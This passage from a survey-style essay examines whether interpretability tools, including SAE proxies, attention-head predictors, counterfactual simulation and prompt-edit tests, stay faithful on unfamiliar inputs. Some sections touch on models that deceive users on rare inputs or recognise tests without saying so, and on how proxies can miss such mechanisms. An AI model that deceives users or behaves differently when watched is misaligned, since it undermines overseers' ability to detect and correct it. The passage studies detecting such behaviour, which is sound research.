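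Lim and colleagues included this method in their tests. With it, GPT-2's transcoder had a comprehensiveness of 0.740 on HaluEval, almost the same as the ordinary version's 0.737. This isn't surprising, because what a model writes unprompted may not resemble what people will later ask it, so its own text can also be a narrow sample.

If a proxy can't be made reliable in advance, it would still help to know when it is failing. Reconstruction error is an obvious warning signal because researchers can compute it for each input as it arrives, without labels. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tried this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used an SAE to strengthen the features active in an image, which often improved CLIP's classification. To measure the error, they divided the squared reconstruction error by the image vector's squared distance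 from the average, so a value above 1 means the SAE does worse than always guessing the average.

With a single SAE trained on three image collections, the error was about 0.21 on one of them, and the intervention raised accuracy by 3.56 percentage points. On a collection of bird photographs, the error was about 1.93, and the intervention lowered accuracy by 2.95 points. On aircraft photographs, which were not in the SAE's training data, the intervention lowered accuracy from 24.87 to 18.57 percent. When Chatzoudis and colleagues skipped the intervention for images whose error exceeded a threshold, accuracy on the aircraft returned to 24.87 percent, because almost all of those images exceeded it.

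The signal can allow the intervention where it lowers accuracy and block it where it would help. On satellite images, the strictest threshold let 54 percent of the images through, and accuracy was 30.39 percent, compared with 31.61 percent for the unmodified model and 30.76 percent for the intervention without a threshold. On food photographs, the intervention would have helped slightly, but the same threshold blocked it on every image.

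The two invented examples suggest that reconstruction error can reveal when activations have moved somewhere the dictionary doesn't cover, but not when a small missing piece has started to matter. In the first, the error jumps from 0 to 9 on the new inputs, which anyone monitoring it would notice. In the second, the proxy loses 9 out of 109 at every depth, whether or not it picks the right bracket.

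### A certificate for SAE proxies

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, aim for a mathematical guarantee. From a test sample, they calculate a ceiling that the original model's average prediction loss stays below with 95 percent confidence. They could do this more tightly by testing the original model directly. They go through the proxy because a low ceiling then shows that the SAE has preserved much of what the model needs for its predictions. The ceiling is the sum of four parts:

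- the proxy's own loss
- the average difference in loss between proxy and original
- a penalty for inputs that need features missing from an earlier calibration sample
- a margin for sampling error

For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, tested on 10,000 short sequences, these came to about 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits. The total is 7.9 bits, compared with 16.97 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it beats uniform guessing, which is a weak standard. At layer 30, the proxy and the original agree on the most likely next token only 67 percent of the time. At layer 20 they agree only 36 percent of the time, yet even a stricter version of the certificate is informative with 450,000 test sequences. At layer 4, where they agree less than 1 percent of the time, no amount of testing would be enough.

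The guarantee assumes that the test sequences are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs it covers, so a certificate calculated from clean English doesn't cover corrupted text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also calculated certificates for two kinds of corrupted text, each from 70,000 sequences of that kind. The certificate was still informative when 15 percent of the tokens were replaced at random, but not when all the tokens were random.

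## Can a look inside a network still predict its behavior on new inputs?

Even when simplified proxies fail, researchers may still be able to predict a network's behavior from its internals by studying the original model directly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with networks trained on brackets. They used each network's attention on familiar strings to predict how it would treat unfamiliar ones.

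### One training set, two rules

Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Half the training strings were balanced, like (()), and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like)). Two different rules fit this data perfectly. Write o(j) and c(j) for the number of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n:

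counting rule: valid if o(n) = c(n)

nesting rule: valid if o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j

The rules disagree about strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but close a bracket before opening it. The training data contained no such strings, and the unfamiliar test set consisted of 1,000 of them. A network will accept them all if it counts brackets and reject them all if it checks nesting.

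Every network was at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, 66 networks accepted everything and 28 rejected at least 90 percent. Another 18, all with a single layer, accepted a string whenever it began with an opening bracket. They can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the invalid ones. The rule may be left over from early in training, with no visible effect until the inputs change. In some cases, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data shifted accuracy on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

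To predict a network's rule, Li and colleagues examined how it attends from the end of a familiar string, where it makes its decision. A position is a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing than opening brackets. In "()))", positions 3 and 4 are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if every violation gets more attention than every other position, or if every violation gets less. A head is hierarchical if it does this on at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Only the nesting rule uses violations, so a network with a hierarchical head probably follows that rule.

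This guess was usually right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Of the networks that rejected more than half, 68 percent had such a head. However, a cutoff of half is lenient, and two-layer networks tend to nest anyway.

A stricter measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen network that nests gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On held-out networks, the hierarchical-head test reached 0.85, but a formula that used only the training settings, such as the number of layers, reached 0.95. Looking inside was therefore less accurate than using the results of earlier networks with the same settings. When Li and colleagues held out every network with a particular combination of settings, the formula fell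 to 0.54 and the head test to 0.73. This suggests that looking inside is most useful for a network unlike those already tested. Large language models usually fit that description, since nobody trains hundreds of copies to compare.

A second population had 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the network should move "does" to the front. Moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main clause's auxiliary give the same result on all the training sentences, but not on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In 59 of the networks, an early head attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of these 59, 76 percent favored the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and they made up 85 percent of all the networks that did. By these figures, about 53 of the 79 networks favored the rule,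 so guessing it for every network would have been right 67 percent of the time. Only about 8 of the 20 networks without such a head favored the rule, so the head does help predict behavior, but it is a much weaker sign than in the bracket networks.

### A pattern that predicts a rule without causing it

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by removing it. Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention in the bracket networks with equal attention to all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average. The effects on unfamiliar strings were large, and the correlation between the accuracy changes on familiar and unfamiliar strings was only 0.24. Testing familiar strings alone would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

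Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise they attend more to positions without violations. Networks with either type are more likely to nest. Removing the attention patterns made networks with violation-detecting heads nest less, as expected, but made networks with sign-matching heads nest more. Sign-matching heads therefore predict nesting even though their attention patterns reduce it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

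This reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. Li and colleagues found it by sorting the heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings, which someone making a prediction wouldn't know. When they sorted by behavior on familiar strings instead, removing either type tended to reduce nesting. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to violations on unfamiliar ones. In the question-forming networks, removing the predictive heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction. Li and colleagues describe the reversal as "a proof of existence", not a general result.

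### Has the model solved the problem in the usual way?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, relied much more on causal tests. They tried to predict whether a language model's answer to a particular input is correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: finding the name that appears only once in a sentence, judging whether a price falls within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter. For each task, they changed the inputs in two ways that should not affect how to solve it, such as adding typos or writing the names in Chinese.

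Their best method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose the new input is "Anna and Ben were at the shop. Anna gave a book to", and the model answers "Ben".

1. Using familiar inputs, the researcher finds the variable that carries the answer. Earlier research had found that, in this task, the model works out whether the right name came first or second. A search then finds the directions in the model's internal vectors that hold this variable, by checking that swapping them between two inputs changes the answer as expected.
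2. The researcher runs the model on the new input and records the values along those directions.
3. The researcher transplants these values into k familiar inputs that the model answers correctly, and leaves everything else in them unchanged. Since "Ben" was the second name, each of these inputs should now produce its own second name.
4. The score is the share of the k transplants that give the expected answer.

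A low score suggests that the model reached "Ben" by some other route, in which case the answer is less likely to be right.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 kinds of change, and it raised average AUROC by 13.84 percent over earlier baselines, which included the model's own confidence and classifiers trained on internal vectors without regard to what the vectors do. The advantage can grow as the inputs become less familiar. In one version of the city task, the prompt contained two worked examples from a single country. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy was 89 percent, and its confidence predicted its errors about as well as counterfactual simulation did (AUROC of 0.933 against 0.932). With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and the best AUROC from confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

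The method has to run the original model on the new input and then k more times, so it can't predict anything before the input exists. It predicts only whether the model's answer is right, since the answer itself is already known by step 2. The researcher also needs some idea of the algorithm in advance. The exam questions range from law to algebra and shared only the multiple-choice format, and on familiar questions the causal methods did no better than confidence.

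### Are causal tests the right standard?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behavior, while Li and colleagues found useful signals in attention heads whose removal changed nothing. These views are compatible because they concern different kinds of prediction. Li and colleagues compared many networks, and a side effect of learning a rule can identify the networks that learned it even if it doesn't cause their behavior. Huang and colleagues followed one network across many inputs, where a side effect that is present whether the answer is right or wrong can't help predict which answers are right.

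The causal tests also differ in the inputs they use. Removing attention on familiar strings revealed little about its role on unfamiliar ones, whereas counterfactual simulation takes its values from the new input and so tests what the model computes there. Even so, Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when it goes on to make a mistake. A feature can therefore pass a causal test on familiar inputs and still be a poor predictor.

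Neither study overturns the results of Friedman and colleagues, because neither replaces part of the network with a proxy. Friedman and colleagues asked whether a proxy would match the network's individual predictions, many of which depend on fine distinctions between bracket depths. Li and colleagues predicted only which of two known rules each network follows. A rough picture of a network can be good enough to identify its rule but too rough to match its individual predictions. Li and colleagues also relied heavily on knowing the candidate rules in advance. The rule about the first bracket was not one of the two candidates, and the researchers discovered it only when they ran the networks on unfamiliar strings.

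### Faithful to which questions?

These disputes are partly about what "faithful" means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study whose standard statistics detected responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It proposes to treat an explanation e as a simpler model that answers questions about a network, and to judge it by its expected error over a stated distribution of questions, μ:

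L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q), for questions q drawn from μ

D measures how far apart the two answers are. Suppose each question is "What does the network output on input x?", with x drawn from a set P, and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Then L(e) = 1 − F(P), where F(P) is the agreement between proxy and original, and the faithfulness drop is the increase in L when x is drawn from unfamiliar inputs instead of familiar ones. Questions can also be about what the network would output if someone removed a head or transplanted a vector. An explanation can do well on one distribution of questions and badly on another, so readers learn little from a claim that it is faithful unless the claim specifies which questions it covers.

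A more fundamental problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well but predict different outputs on unseen data. In the bracket networks, for example, "it counts" and "it nests" both predict the familiar outputs of all 270 networks almost perfectly, so no number of further tests on familiar outputs could choose between them. Adding the right questions can separate the two rules, and strings like )( are enough to do so here. Restricting the questions doesn't help, because asking fewer can only let more explanations fit perfectly.

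One objection is that researchers could pick whichever questions favor their explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and proposes only that they declare the choice, so that readers can judge it. That is reasonable for most research, but in safety work the most important inputs may be ones that nobody has collected, and researchers can't estimate an average error over questions they can't sample.

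### When a search finds nothing

Safety researchers would like to use interpretability to check for dangerous behavior that ordinary testing misses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that dates from 2024, describes the hope of a "test set for safety" and notes that this requires the analysis to hold off-distribution. In one encouraging result, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained only on the model's processing of text also worked on images, though the paper calls such observations very preliminary.

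A negative finding is especially hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the example of a researcher who looks for a mechanism of deception in a proxy and finds none. Two networks can produce the same outputs by different algorithms, so the original model may have the mechanism even if the proxy doesn't. A proxy can also contain mechanisms that the original lacks.

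A proxy can agree with a model on nearly all ordinary inputs and still miss the behavior a researcher is looking for. If a model deceives its users on one input in 100,000, a proxy that leaves out the mechanism responsible could match it on the other 99.999 percent and be wrong about every case of deception. A method that keeps only what matters for typical inputs could easily produce such a proxy.

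Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they searched (for example, only the parts of a circuit with the highest attribution scores) and combine the search with behavioral and adversarial tests. They also suggest transplant experiments to check whether a proxy's mechanisms correspond to the original's. These experiments can confirm a mechanism that the proxy contains, but they are less useful for one it lacks, because the researcher has nothing to transplant.

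### Testing explanations by editing prompts

Developers already use interpretability tools on questions with no known answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, cite Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, for which the company used such tools to look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so. Nobody can check the tools' output in those cases, so the researchers tested similar tools on questions with checkable answers.

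A system called CHIVE samples a model's responses to real user prompts, looks for unexpected behavior, and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Each experiment produces a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behavior occurs. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15.

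A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools. One tool answers questions about Gemma's internal vectors, another describes them in prose, and the third lists their active SAE features. On 1,294 claims, the AUROC was 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The results were much the same with GPT-5.5 as the predictor, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did markedly worse with two of the tools.

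The tools did change the predictions, mostly toward expecting no effect. With the prose descriptions, accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that made no difference, but fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that did. In one example, Gemma turned a headline about a TV star who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story about secret charity. Replacing "crew" with "fans" stopped this. The tool's description of the vector at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s TV show, and the predictor became more confident that the word didn't matter. It treated the lack of a visible cause as evidence that there was none, which is a small-scale example of the mistake that Barez and colleagues warn about.

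Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior. The training helped considerably, but a different model trained on the same records of past behavior predicted the changes just as well. So the improvement seems to have come from the records, and there was no sign that a model has special access to its own internals.

These results cover only tools that read a model's internal vectors. The predictor could not intervene on the model, since that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had deliberately trained a hidden behavior into a model. An edited prompt is usually close to the original, so the results don't cover radically unfamiliar inputs. If anything, that makes the results more discouraging, because behavior on similar inputs should be easier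 to predict.

### Calls for tests on unfamiliar inputs

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should routinely test their claims out of distribution. An explanation that identifies a real mechanism should still predict behavior on inputs that preserve the mechanism but break competing shortcuts. The strings with equal totals and bad nesting test this, because counting and nesting give different answers on them.

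*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. Suppose that in a network's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the network choose the Spanish masculine article "el" could represent either "doctor" or "man". If it represents "doctor", the network is biased, but if it represents "man", the network may not be. Only sentences that separate the two, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor, can show which one the neuron represents.

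Biderman and colleagues' condition is hard to check in advance. A quarter of the sign-matching heads in the bracket networks behaved differently on unfamiliar strings, and a researcher could not have predicted this from the strings themselves. If an explanation fails on new inputs, the mechanism it describes may never have existed, or it may have stopped working on those inputs.

Lee and colleagues also propose using explanations to decide which inputs to test. A researcher would study a network on familiar inputs, work out where its mechanism looks fragile, and write difficult cases before seeing any failure. For Friedman and colleagues' bracket network, a researcher who suspected that a proxy captured nesting depth only approximately could have written sentences with many brackets open at once.
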